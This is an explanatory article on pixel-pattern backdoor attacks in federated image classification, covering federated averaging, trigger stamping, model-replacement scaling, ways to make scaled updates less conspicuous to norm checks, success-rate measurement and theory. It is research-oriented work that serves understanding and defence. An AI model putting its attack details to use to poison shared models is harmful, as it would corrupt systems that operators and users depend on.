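# Pixel-pattern backdoor attacks in federated learning

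## What is a pixel-pattern backdoor in federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Participants, such as thousands of phones or a few hospitals, each train a copy of the model on their own data and send only the changed model to a central server, which merges the results. A pixel-pattern backdoor is a hidden rule that a dishonest participant trains into the shared model. When a small fixed pattern of pixels appears on an image, such as a white square in one corner, the model puts the image in a class that the attacker chose in advance. The model works as it should on images without the pattern, so ordinary testing gives little sign of the backdoor.

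### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phone keyboards and photo apps in mind, where people would rather not upload the most useful training data. In each round of training, the server picks some participants, called clients, at random and sends them the current global model. Each client trains the model for a few passes over its own data and returns the result. A client's update is the difference between the model it returns and the one it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model, and draws a new set of clients for the next round.

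The averaging rule goes by the name of federated averaging, or FedAvg:

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

G(t) is the list of the global model's weights at round t. L_i is the list of weights that client i returns, so L_i − G(t) is that client's update. Σ adds up the updates of all clients picked in the round, n is the number of those clients, and η (eta) is the server's learning rate, which controls how far the global model moves in one round. When η = 1, the new global model is the average of the returned models.

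*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule in this form. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) uses the same formula but lets n stand for all clients in the system, not only those picked for the round, which changes what η means. Bagdasaryan's image experiments picked 10 of 100 clients per round, with n = 100 and η = 1. Xie's main experiments on the same kind of images also picked 10 of 100, but with n = 10 and η = 0.1. In both cases, each update was multiplied by one hundredth. A malicious update shrinks by the same factor, but the attacker can offset this by enlarging it beforehand (model replacement).

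The original 2016 rule weighted each client by the amount of data it held. Much of the backdoor research instead weights all clients equally, because a malicious client could lie about the size of its dataset, according to *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences. If ten clients hold 500 images each and one of them claims 5,000, its share of the average under the original rule jumps from a tenth to a little over half.

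### Uneven data and hidden updates

Two features of federated learning make life harder for anyone who wants to police the updates.

The first is that clients hold different kinds of data. One person photographs mostly cats and another mostly trucks, so neither collection is representative of the whole. Data are "IID" (independent and identically distributed) when every client's share is like a random draw from the common pool, and non-IID when it isn't. McMahan's group treated non-IID data as a defining property of the setting. This complicates security because honest updates then differ a good deal from one another, so an odd-looking update may come from an honest client with unusual photos.

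Researchers mostly study all this in simulation, on public image sets that they divide among imaginary clients. Five sets recur:

- MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels in shades of grey, in ten classes.
- Fashion-MNIST keeps that format but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories.
- FEMNIST has about 805,000 images of handwritten characters, grouped by the person who wrote them.
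- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32×32 pixels, in ten classes.
- GTSRB has more than 50,000 photographs of German road signs in 43 classes.

FEMNIST is naturally non-IID because each client holds one writer's handwriting. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, experimenters have to create the unevenness, usually by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions. A smaller value of its parameter, α, makes the mixes more uneven. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9 on CIFAR-10, while Xie and colleagues and Dao and colleagues used 0.5.

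The other feature is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. It is meant to protect privacy, since an update can leak what is in the data behind it. In a simple keyboard model, for example, the weights that changed reveal which words the user typed. In the basic scheme described by Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose that for one weight, client A's change is 3, client B's is 5, and their secret number is 40. The server receives 43 from A and −35 from B. The server can learn little from either number alone, but they add up to 8, the correct total. The full protocol does this for every weight and every pair of clients, in arithmetic that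 wraps around so that a masked value looks entirely random. It also lets the server recover the total when up to a third of the clients drop out halfway.

Secure aggregation keeps the server from seeing individual clients' updates, but it doesn't protect the model from a dishonest client, and the 2016 protocol assumes that all clients follow the rules. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that secure aggregation makes a backdoor attack easier, because the server can neither spot a strange update nor trace it to its sender. How much this matters in practice depends on the system. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Google's account of its production system, describes secure aggregation as optional and, because of the computation it requires, limited to groups of at most hundreds of devices. The server then combines the group totals without secure aggregation.

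### Where the pattern came from

The fixed pattern is older than its use in federated learning. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined a risk to companies that pay an outside firm to train a model or that download a finished one. The supplier might hand over a network that passes every test the customer runs but misbehaves when it receives a secret signal.

BadNets first tested the backdoor on MNIST, using either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. It added copies of some training images, stamped with the pixel or pattern and falsely labeled, and trained the network normally. One series of experiments taught the network to read one particular digit as another whenever the single pixel was present, covering all 90 possible pairs. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of stamped images,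 and the error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. Networks trained to read every stamped digit as the next one up had first-layer filters that responded to the backdoor pattern and apparently to little else.

Later work in federated learning kept the stamp, but the attacker usually tries to make the model assign stamped images of every class to a single target class, rather than mislabel one digit as another. The attacker also has much less power, because a malicious client contributes only one of the updates that are averaged, whereas the supplier in the 2017 scenario ran the whole training process.

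### One image, from stamping to use

The pattern is the trigger, and the class that the attacker wants for every stamped image is the target label. Xie and colleagues write the attacker's two aims as one sum to maximise. With R(x) for image x after stamping, τ for the target label, and y for the true label of an ordinary image, the malicious client looks for weights that make

Σ P[G(R(x)) = τ] + Σ P[G(x) = y]

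as large as possible. The left sum runs over the images it stamps and rewards the model for answering τ. The right sum runs over the images it leaves alone and rewards correct answers, which keeps up clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. An attacker who neglected the right-hand side would wreck the model, and somebody would notice.

A malicious client might hold a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck, which has 32×32 = 1,024 pixels. In Xie's set-up, the full trigger is four white strips near the top left corner, each six pixels wide and one pixel high, so it turns 24 pixels white, or 2.3% of the picture. Xie's own attack splits the strips among several clients, but in the ordinary version the client stamps all four on the picture. The client then changes the label from "truck" to "bird". The client should stamp the original picture, before the software rescales the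 pixel values for training, because an attacker will later have to stamp the trigger on original pictures too. Dao and colleagues found that most published attack code does these steps in the wrong order.

The network trains on the stamped truck along with many normal images. It learns from batches of 64 images, and in both Bagdasaryan's and Xie's CIFAR-10 experiments, 5 of the 64 carried the trigger. At first the network classifies the stamped truck as "truck". The training algorithm compares this output with the label "bird" and adjusts the weights so that "bird" scores a little higher next time. But other batches contain unstamped trucks labeled "truck", which push the weights in the opposite direction. The white strips appear in all the stamped images and none of the unstamped ones, so over many batches the network learns to associate the strips with "bird" and still classifies unstamped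 trucks as "truck".

The backdoor can fail if the attacker trains on too few ordinary images. When Bagdasaryan's team planted a pixel pattern by model replacement, they had to train the malicious model on 20,000 ordinary images as well, or it classified most images as birds, with or without the pattern. That is two fifths of CIFAR-10's training images, and far more than the 640 that each client had in their other image experiments.

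The client returns its update, and the server averages it with the others. If enough of the update survives the averaging, over one round or many, the global model follows the rule on every device that uses it. It still labels a new photograph of a truck "truck", but labels it "bird" if someone paints the same 24 pixels white.

### Counting the hits

The attack success rate, or ASR, says how often this works:

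ASR = (stamped test images from other classes that the model labels τ) / (all stamped test images from other classes)

*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviews attacks that several clients carry out together. It defines a backdoor's success as the probability that a stamped image receives the target label, given that its true label is different.

The restriction to images "from other classes" matters because a model with no backdoor labels these as birds only by mistake. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* specifies 10,000 test images with exactly 1,000 in each class, so 9,000 remain once the birds are excluded. If the model misclassifies 10% of these and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it labels about 1.1% as birds, which is the baseline without an attack. Dao and colleagues report rates as low as 0.0% on CIFAR-10 where a defence stopped the attack.

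If the backdoor's success rate is measured on all 10,000 test images, it includes the 1,000 birds, which a good model labels "bird" anyway. The rate therefore starts at about 10% before the attacker has achieved anything. The 2018 pixel-pattern experiment measured the rate this way, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported that plain data poisoning failed completely and stayed at 10%, which they describe as random prediction. An accurate model that ignores the stamp would also score 10%, and this seems the likelier explanation because the model was still doing its main job well.

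If the model still classifies stamped birds as birds, the all-class figure equals 10% plus nine tenths of the ASR. An ASR of 50% therefore becomes 55%, while an ASR of 100% stays at 100%. The choice of scale greatly affects claims about weak attacks but hardly affects a claim that an attack works nearly every time.

### What the attacker controls

The usual threat model assumes that the attacker fully controls one or more clients, such as phones infected with malware. On those clients, the attacker can alter the images and labels, change the learning rate or the number of training passes, edit the trained weights before sending them, and vary all of this from round to round. The attacker cannot change the server's averaging rule or other clients' data, training or updates.

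The attacker normally cannot choose when its clients take part. In the main CIFAR-10 tests of Dao and colleagues, the attacker controls 10 of 100 clients, and the server selects 10 at random each round. Each round includes one malicious client on average, but about a third of rounds include none. The malicious fraction, which is the share of all clients that the attacker controls, must therefore be distinguished from the malicious share in any given round.

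Any result about a defence depends on what the attacker and the server are assumed to know, and researchers make different assumptions. Bagdasaryan's group assume that the attacker knows how the server screens updates, following the principle in cryptography that a defence should not depend on secrecy. Dao's group assume that the attacker doesn't know the server's rule. They also assume that the server can see every individual update, which secure aggregation would prevent, but has no clean images of its own for testing.

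### Is it the weaker threat?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues were less impressed by pixel patterns than by semantic backdoors, which respond to something already present in the scene. One of theirs made the model label cars with racing stripes as birds, without anyone having to edit the pictures. They also imagine an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. With a semantic backdoor, every car running the model would make this mistake at every billboard showing the advertisement, and the attacker would never have to go near one.

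They also compared pixel patterns with adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly, often invisibly, so that an unpoisoned model misclassifies them. An adversarial example exploits weaknesses the model already has, so the attacker needs no access to training. A pixel-pattern attacker has to both poison the training and alter the image when the model is used. They called such backdoors "strictly weaker than adversarial transformations" because someone able to alter the image could already fool an unpoisoned model.

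This argument is strong when the attacker can freely edit the digital file and compute an adversarial change. But a trigger can also be a physical object. Gu and colleagues stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and their backdoored network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. They tested one photograph on a centrally trained network, so the result shows only that a physical trigger can work. Gu's team acknowledge that other researchers have also made adversarial stickers for road signs, but the design of those stickers depends on the model's weaknesses, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose an inconspicuous sticker.

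A fixed trigger is also easy to use. Once it is in the model, anybody who knows the pattern can apply it to any image, with no computation and no further access to the model. This advantage is limited, because researchers have also found universal perturbations, which are single adversarial patterns that fool a model on many different images. An attack can also combine the two. Dao and colleagues tested a backdoor called IBA, whose trigger the attacker tunes against the current global model, and saw success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any client had poisoned anything. The 2018 objection is strong for a trigger like that, because much of the effect was available without interfering with training.

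A plain pattern has much less effect on a network that hasn't been backdoored. In one of Gu's road-sign tests, a yellow square on the signs lowered an honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the same square was 1.3%. Nearly all of the damage therefore came from the backdoor training. Gu's team also expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are solved, because neural networks are meant to notice features and treat them specially. This is a reasonable argument rather than a finding.

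Pixel-pattern backdoors are also useful for research because they are easy to measure. To test their semantic backdoors on CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan's group had three held-out photographs for each feature, which they rotated and cropped into 1,000 variants. With a pixel pattern such as a white square, which can go on any picture, an experimenter can stamp all 9,000 test images that are not birds and count how many the model classifies as birds.

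## How does a malicious client's update survive averaging?

A malicious client can easily train a model that contains the backdoor, because it controls its own training completely. Making the backdoor survive averaging is harder, because in the best-known experiments the server multiplies each update by one hundredth before adding it to the global model. The attacker can send poisoned updates over many rounds, or enlarge a single update so much that one hundredth of it is enough to plant the backdoor.

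### Poisoning the local model

The poisoning ratio is the share of a malicious client's training images that carry the trigger and the target label. It ranged from about 8% to 31% across two studies. Xie and colleagues stamped the trigger on 5 of every 64 images in a training batch for CIFAR-10 and 20 of 64 for MNIST, while Dao and colleagues stamped it on 20 of 64 in their image tests.

The unstamped images are essential. If every image in the batch were labeled "bird", the network could get every answer right by raising its score for "bird" whatever the picture showed, and training would never single out the white strips. With correctly labeled trucks and cats in the batch, that shortcut gives wrong answers. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, trained on the original and stamped versions of the same images. A handwritten 9 keeps its label,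 while the same 9 with the pattern is labeled 1, so only the pattern distinguishes the two.

Xie and colleagues increased the share of each batch stamped with the trigger, using enlarged updates. The attack success rate (ASR) rose and then fell. When they stamped the whole batch, the MNIST model gave every input the target label, with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of about 10%. The trigger has no effect in such a model, so a high ASR means little unless clean accuracy is also high. On CIFAR-10, the global model lost its accuracy on the main task and took about 90 rounds to regain it.

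Malicious clients usually train for longer than honest ones, but in smaller steps. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, honest clients made two passes over their data at a learning rate of 0.1. Malicious clients made six passes, starting at 0.05 and dividing the rate by ten after every two passes. The model learns the backdoor thoroughly over the extra passes, while the small steps keep it close to the global model.

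### Why one ordinary update does almost nothing

Suppose one weight in the global model is 0.50 and the backdoor requires it to be 0.80. The malicious client's update for this weight is 0.30. With n = 100 and η = 1, the server multiplies this update by 1/100 and adds 0.003 to the weight. The weight becomes 0.503, so averaging removes 99% of the attacker's change.

The server shrinks honest updates by the same factor, but honest clients are training for the same task. If all ten clients in a round change a weight in the same direction because that helps the model recognise trucks, their contributions add up. Only the malicious client is training the backdoor, so no other client's update reinforces it.

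A network labels a truck as a bird only when its score for "bird" overtakes its score for "truck". Moving the model 1% of the way to a backdoored one rarely takes it that far, so the attack's success rate doesn't rise in proportion to the step. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight triggers of 24 pixels each, with a single attacker sending an update of ordinary size in one round. The average success rate was 1.68% on CIFAR-10 and 0.35% on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 models were a little under 80% accurate, and a model like that would put about 2% of images in any given wrong class by mistake, so the attack had no visible effect.

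### Repeating the update

The client can try again in the next round. If the backdoored model stayed fixed and honest clients didn't change the weight, each attempt would close 1% of the remaining gap. The weight in the example would cover 63% of the distance after 100 rounds and 87% after 200, reaching about 0.76. Real training is less regular, because honest updates also move the weight and the attacker starts from the latest global model each time. But honest clients have no stamped images, so nothing in their data directly contradicts the rule that white strips mean "bird", and the attacker's small changes can accumulate.

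Researchers call this a multi-shot attack. When Nguyen and colleagues kept their single attacker in every round for 200 rounds, still with updates of ordinary size, the average success rate reached 85.86% on CIFAR-10 and 97.18% on MNIST. The weight of each update was again 1/100. (The paper gives the server's learning rate as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, but only 0.1 fits its scaling factor of 100.)

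The weakness of this result is that the attacker takes part in every round. When a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, any one client takes part in about 20 of 200 rounds. Xie and colleagues also placed their attackers in every round, partly to remove the effect of chance. Dao and colleagues list three set-ups in earlier work: an attacker who takes part in only one round with an enlarged update, one who returns at a fixed interval, and attackers who take part continuously. For their main tests, they chose random selection because they considered it more practical. Malicious clients attacked whenever the server picked them, and an unscaled fixed pattern reached 58.2% on CIFAR-10.

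The server's learning rate η also matters because the server multiplies each update by η/n. Raising η gives every poisoned update more weight, and Dao and colleagues found that it made the fixed-pattern attack take effect faster and succeed more often while the attack lasted.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed a single-shot attack, which needs only one round. The attacker trains a complete backdoored model, X, then calculates the update that will turn the global model into X when the server averages it with the other clients' updates.

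The derivation starts from the averaging rule. Let L_m be the model that the malicious client returns, and let S be the sum of the honest updates in that round. The attacker wants the new global model to equal X:

X = G(t) + (η/n) [(L_m − G(t)) + S]

Solving for the malicious update gives

L_m − G(t) = (n/η)(X − G(t)) − S

The attacker cannot see S. But if the honest updates nearly cancel, S is close to zero and the attacker can leave it out:

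L_m ≈ G(t) + γ(X − G(t)), where γ = n/η

The client therefore trains X as usual, subtracts the global model from it, and multiplies the difference by the scaling factor γ before sending it. With n = 100 and η = 1, the factor is 100. To add 0.30 to the weight in the earlier example, the client reports a change of 30. The server multiplies this by 1/100 and adds the resulting 0.30, which brings the weight to 0.80. If the nine honest clients' changes to the same weight total 0.2, they add another 0.002. Nearly all of the attacker's change survives, compared with 1% without scaling.

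The factor depends on how the server averages. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count all clients in n, while *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (2025) derives the same factor with n as the number of clients in the round. If the server takes a plain average of ten updates, each update has a weight of one tenth, so in the second notation n = 10, η = 1, and the factor is only 10.

| Set-up | n | η | Weight of one update | Scaling factor |
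|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 (all clients) | 1 | 1/100 | 100 |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, predicting the next word in Reddit posts | about 80,000 (all clients) | 800 | about 1/100 | about 100 |
| Xie and colleagues, single-shot attack on CIFAR-10 | 10 (clients in the round) | 0.1 | 1/100 | 100 |
| Plain average of ten updates | 10 (clients in the round) | 1 | 1/10 | 10 |

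The factor of 100 that recurs in these papers depends on the chosen settings, not just the number of clients. The Reddit system had about 800 times as many clients as the CIFAR-10 one, but the attacker needed the same factor because the server's learning rate was 800 times higher.

A test that used a plain average is consistent with the smaller value. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) trained a digit classifier with ten clients, one of which tried to make the model classify every 4 as a 7. This attack used no pixel pattern, but the averaging works the same way. Multiplying the malicious update by a factor below 10 could introduce the backdoor, but it became effective relative to the model's overall accuracy only at factors of 10 or more.

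### Do honest updates really cancel?

Putting the scaled update back into the averaging rule, without assuming anything about the honest clients, gives

G(t+1) = X + (η/n) S

The new global model is X plus what the honest clients would have contributed without the attack. The attack works well when their contribution is small compared with the change the attacker wants.

There are two accounts of why the honest clients' combined update should be small late in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that honest updates cancel. Early on, clients are all learning the same common shapes, so their updates point the same way and add up to a large step. Once the model has learned these shapes, each update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data, and these largely offset one another across clients. *SparseFed* (2021) argues that most honest updates are themselves close to zero near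 the end of training, because the learning rate has fallen to a very low value.

Cancellation seems the better explanation for the 2018 experiments. Bagdasaryan and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 model that was already 91% accurate and trained it for another 100 rounds without lowering the honest clients' learning rate. In that time, 28 of the 100 clients each sent back a model with only 10% accuracy at least once. These clients were honest and their updates were clearly far from zero, but the average still behaved well.

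Even then, the updates do not fully cancel. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that different clients' updates were almost at right angles to each other. Nine updates of equal length at right angles add up to three times the length of one. Multiplied by 1/100, that sum is 3% of the length of an ordinary update, which hardly disturbs the attack. Under a plain average of ten, it would be 30%.

This may help explain why the honest updates did not cancel out in experiments by Wu and colleagues, who used a plain average with every client in every round. They replaced the theoretical factor with one between 1 and the number of clients, adjusted to the data. The factor had to be higher when clients' data were more similar. The formula is a rough guide to how large the update should be, and it is most accurate near convergence and when each client has little weight.

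### The 2018 pixel-pattern experiment

Bagdasaryan and colleagues mainly studied semantic backdoors and added a pixel pattern for completeness. They used CIFAR-10 and a light version of the ResNet-18 image network with 2.7 million weights. Each round included 10 of the 100 clients, and the target label was "bird". They compared model replacement, at a scaling factor of 100, with poisoning the training data without scaling the update.

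Model replacement put the pixel-pattern backdoor into the global model, with results similar to those for semantic backdoors, whose success rate jumped to almost 100% right after the attack. Poisoned data alone left backdoor accuracy at 10%, the same as with no attack when images from all classes are counted.

That failure is expected when an update enters the average only once or a few times, with a weight of 1/100. Nguyen and colleagues later found that a single unscaled update failed too, but their 200-round attack, also unscaled and with the same weight per update, succeeded on most stamped images. The 2018 result therefore shows that a brief, unscaled attack is too weak under this averaging rule, not that an attacker has to scale up its updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues described unscaled poisoning as very slow and dependent on frequent selection, and it worked in their semantic tests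 when the attacker controlled a fifth of the clients.

The successful attack needed 20,000 ordinary images to avoid overfitting. Overfitting is more harmful with model replacement because the client's model replaces the global model almost entirely, and its faults carry over with the backdoor. If the client's model had a weight of 1/100, the other clients' models would dilute both.

Later attacks used far less data but had side effects. Nguyen and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, giving each about 500 images. One update scaled by 100 raised the attack's average success rate from 1.68% to 99.82%, but clean accuracy dropped substantially in the same round and recovered only with further training. Some of that success may have come from the model assigning the target label too freely, as in the MNIST case with fully stamped batches. Having many ordinary images reduces this problem,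 but most clients in a real system wouldn't have enough.

### What scaling costs the attacker

Scaling makes a malicious update conspicuously long. An update's length is the distance between the returned model and the global model, so scaling by 100 makes it 100 times as long as the update the client actually trained. Honest updates vary in length when data are non-IID, but rarely by that much. A server that sees individual updates can measure their lengths without any information about triggers. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) suggested capping the length of every update (norm clipping), which would undo most of the scaling. In response, attackers have found ways to make their updates look more ordinary, usually by scaling them less.

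A backdoor can still work when attackers scale their updates by less than they would need to replace the global model completely. In the split-trigger attack of Xie and colleagues, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was already above 90% at a scaling factor of about 40 and barely changed beyond that. The global model only has to move far enough toward the attacker's model, X, for the trigger to outweigh the rest of the image.

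Scaling can also damage the model, which may alert the people who run it. Xie and colleagues found that larger factors lowered clean accuracy in the attacking round on all three of their image sets, most of all for complex networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a factor of 110 reduced clean accuracy to 2.75%. But factors well above 100 did not cause this damage in the word-prediction task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, so the damage depends on the model and the task.

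Several attackers who scale their updates in the same round can overshoot the intended model X. If four clients each send 100 times the same change, the global model moves four times as far as intended. Bagdasaryan and colleagues avoided this by having the malicious clients divide one scaled update among themselves. Xie and colleagues saw the problem with split triggers. When all the attackers sent fully scaled updates in one round, the global model failed at its main task and the attack performed poorly.

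Combining scaling with repetition is risky for the same reason. Nguyen and colleagues had eight independent attackers, each with a different trigger and target, take part for 100 rounds and scale their updates by 12.5. On MNIST, the backdoors had an average success rate of 90%, and clean accuracy stayed at 97%. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 9%, and clean accuracy fell to about 20%. Eight attackers who took part for longer without scaling reached a 77% success rate on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy at 76%.

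*Curse or Redemption?* (2021), a study of how uneven data affect these attacks, likewise found that scaling updates by factors of 5 and 10 raised the success rate only slightly and lowered accuracy. It used unscaled updates for its main experiments and argued that privacy mechanisms make scaling difficult in practice. Mechanisms that limit how much any one client can contribute do make it difficult, but basic secure aggregation sets no such limit and hides the length of each update from the server.

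## Why does the hit rate approach one, and when does it fall short?

The CIFAR-10 models in these experiments classify roughly 74% to 91% of ordinary photographs correctly, yet a backdoor can make them output the target label for more than 99% of stamped ones. The backdoor is more reliable because its rule is simpler than the real task. One pattern predicts the target label perfectly, honest clients have no images that contradict the rule, and every stamped image carries much the same signal. The attack success rate (ASR) is much lower when too little of that signal remains after averaging, or when the network cannot learn to detect the pattern.

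### A simple rule, quickly learned

A network has to combine many clues to tell birds from aeroplanes, none of them fully reliable. Wings, for example, appear on both and are barely visible in some photographs of birds. The white strips, by contrast, are a single clue that correctly predicts the assigned label for every stamped image in a malicious client's training data.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly networks learn such rules in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10's training images with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. For six of the attacks, including the plain BadNets pattern, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes over the data, while the loss on ordinary images fell much more slowly. The network also learned the more successful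 attacks faster. The three slower attacks were less like a fixed stamp with a false label. One added a wave pattern to correctly labeled images, and two worked through the network's internal features.

Four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues tested at different poisoning rates had success rates near 100% when only 0.5% of the training images (250 images) were poisoned. These conditions favoured the attacks, because the researchers switched off data augmentation, the random changes to training images that hinder backdoors.

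Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is a feature like any other, such as a cat's ears, only stronger. A network's margin on an image is the lead of the image's labeled class over the competing classes. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training image with that feature raises the margin on other images that have it. They put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, gave all of these the same label, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data, so some networks were trained on more red squares than others. Networks trained on more squares had a larger margin for the false label on images with the square, while the margins on clean images did not change.

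Adding more stamped images eventually stops helping the attack. In one attack that poisoned 5% of the images, extra stamped images made no difference to networks trained on half the data. They helped again when Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data, which included fewer stamped images. The researchers had assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. This held at first in seven of eight attacks, and it held in the eighth, the 5% attack, after they switched to the smaller samples. The assumption is partly a matter of definition, since a trigger with little influence on the network would make a poor backdoor.

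### No images that contradict it

Honest training does not directly oppose the backdoor, and in some networks it cannot change the weights the backdoor relies on. If the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, training changes each weight in proportion to the pixel's brightness. The corner of an MNIST image is always black, so if black has the value zero, honest training does not change the weights the attacker set for the corner. Most image networks, however, apply the same small filters across the whole image, so training on the rest of the image can still alter the filters that detect the pattern.

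Manoj and Blum (2021) generalised this idea in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Their simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and checks whether the sum is positive. If ordinary images never vary in some direction, as with the black corner, the weight on a pattern there can take any value without changing the classifier's output on ordinary images. They call this freedom "memorization capacity", and in their framework a backdoor is possible exactly when a model has enough of it. If the classifier has many more dimensions than the data use, even a random pattern will work with high probability.

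The theorem assumes that the trained model fits every training image, including the poisoned ones. A network with millions of weights can often fit 50,000 training images, but the model that federated averaging produces may not fit the poisoned images at all.

### A toy model of the flip

Images differ in how firmly the network classifies them. A clear photograph of a truck might have a large margin over "bird", and a blurry one a small margin. Suppose that these margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and that the trigger adds a fixed amount δ (delta) to the score for "bird". An image flips when δ is larger than its margin, so

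ASR = Φ((δ − 5)/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements.

| Trigger's contribution δ | ASR | ASR if only half of δ survives averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 50% | 11% |
| 7 | 84% | 23% |
| 9 | 97.7% | 40% |
| 11 | 99.9% | 60% |

Raising δ from 5 to 7 adds 34 percentage points, but raising it from 9 to 11 adds only about 2. Most images have margins within a fairly narrow range, so a trigger that is somewhat too strong for the typical image is strong enough for nearly all of them. The last column shows the reverse. A malicious client can have a 99.9% success rate on its own machine and still leave the global model with 60%. (In a deep network, halving the change in the weights wouldn't halve δ exactly.)

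Using the same pattern in every image keeps the spread small. Its effect still varies, since white strips stand out on a dark road but disappear against a white sky. If the trigger's contribution varied independently between images with a standard deviation of 1.5, the total spread would be √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, and a trigger with an average δ of 9 would flip 94.5% of the images instead of 97.7%.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) derived a formula of the same form in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. Their theory covers linear classifiers with two classes, on data that vary along bell curves:

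ASR = Φ((α_test h_v − h_μ)/σ)

Here α_test is the trigger's strength on the test image, and h_v is the weight the classifier has learned to give the trigger. Their product corresponds to δ. The average margin is h_μ, and σ is the spread.

A stronger trigger in training can make the weight h_v smaller. Suppose that fitting the poisoned training images takes a push of 10, where the push is the weight times the trigger strength. A trigger of strength 2 then requires a weight of 5, whereas one of strength 10 requires a weight of only 1. If the attacker can later apply only a trigger of strength 2, such as a small sticker, the push is 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. Flynn and colleagues proved that, with the test trigger fixed, the success rate peaks at a finite training strength and then declines. They saw the same rise and fall when they trained a deep network, ResNet-18, on two CIFAR-10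 classes with a 2×2 corner trigger. An attacker who uses the same trigger in training and afterwards should mostly avoid the problem, because in their simplest case h_v times the training strength rises and then levels off.

### A ceiling just below one

In the toy model, the success rate gets as close to 100% as the attacker likes, because δ can grow without limit. Seddik and Seddik (2026) found a lower ceiling in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, which analyses a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. Let S be the distance from the centre of a class to the boundary, in units of the spread within the class. Clean accuracy is then Φ(S). If the attacker poisons a very small share of the data, the highest possible ASR is

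Φ(S + 1/S)

For a model with 93% clean accuracy, S is about 1.5 and the ceiling is 98.5%. Since S + 1/S is never less than 2, the ceiling is never below 97.7%.

A stronger trigger cannot raise this ceiling on the hit rate, because training then gives the trigger less weight. The neuron must also keep responding to the ordinary differences between the classes, so the trigger fails on a few images that are unusually typical of their true class. The exact ceiling is specific to this neuron trained with squared error, and real networks may not share it. But the example shows that a backdoor's hit rate can stay slightly below 100% for reasons unrelated to averaging or defences.

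### From pooled data to averaged updates

All of these results concern centralised training, where one party trains one model on a single pool of data. The findings on speed should carry over to the malicious client's own machine, because the client trains its local model in the same way and can stamp a much larger share of its images than the 0.5% or 10% in the centralised tests. A low hit rate is therefore unlikely to come from a failure to learn the trigger locally. The findings may not carry over to the global model, because none of the five analyses includes averaging.

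Manoj and Blum's result about quantity is the clearest example of a finding that may not carry over to federated learning. In their setting, the attack depends on the number of poisoned images and not on their share, so a fixed number can succeed even in an enormous dataset. The learner has to fit those images however many clean ones surround them. A server that averages updates doesn't have to fit them. Under equal weighting, a client's update has the same influence on the average whether the client has 50 stamped images or 5,000, though the extra images may improve the client's own backdoor.

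### The rate without a defence

Dao and colleagues measured how well a fixed pattern works when the attacker must wait for the server to pick its clients. For CIFAR-10, they first trained a ResNet-18 without an attack for 2,000 rounds, until it was 74% accurate, on clients with at most 500 images each. The attack then ran for 300 rounds. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. Each malicious client had its own data and stamped a 5×5 pattern on 20 of every 64 training images.

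The test on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, used the same malicious fraction, poisoning ratio and window. The server picked 30 of the 3,550 clients per round, and the pattern was 4×4 pixels. Dao's group also tested a single-shot attack, in which all the malicious clients took part in one round and used model replacement.

| Fixed pattern, plain averaging | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-shot, average of the last 30 rounds of the window | 58.2% | 65.2% |
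| Multi-shot, highest round | 70.5% | 67.9% |
| Single-shot with model replacement | 99.4% | 87.6% |

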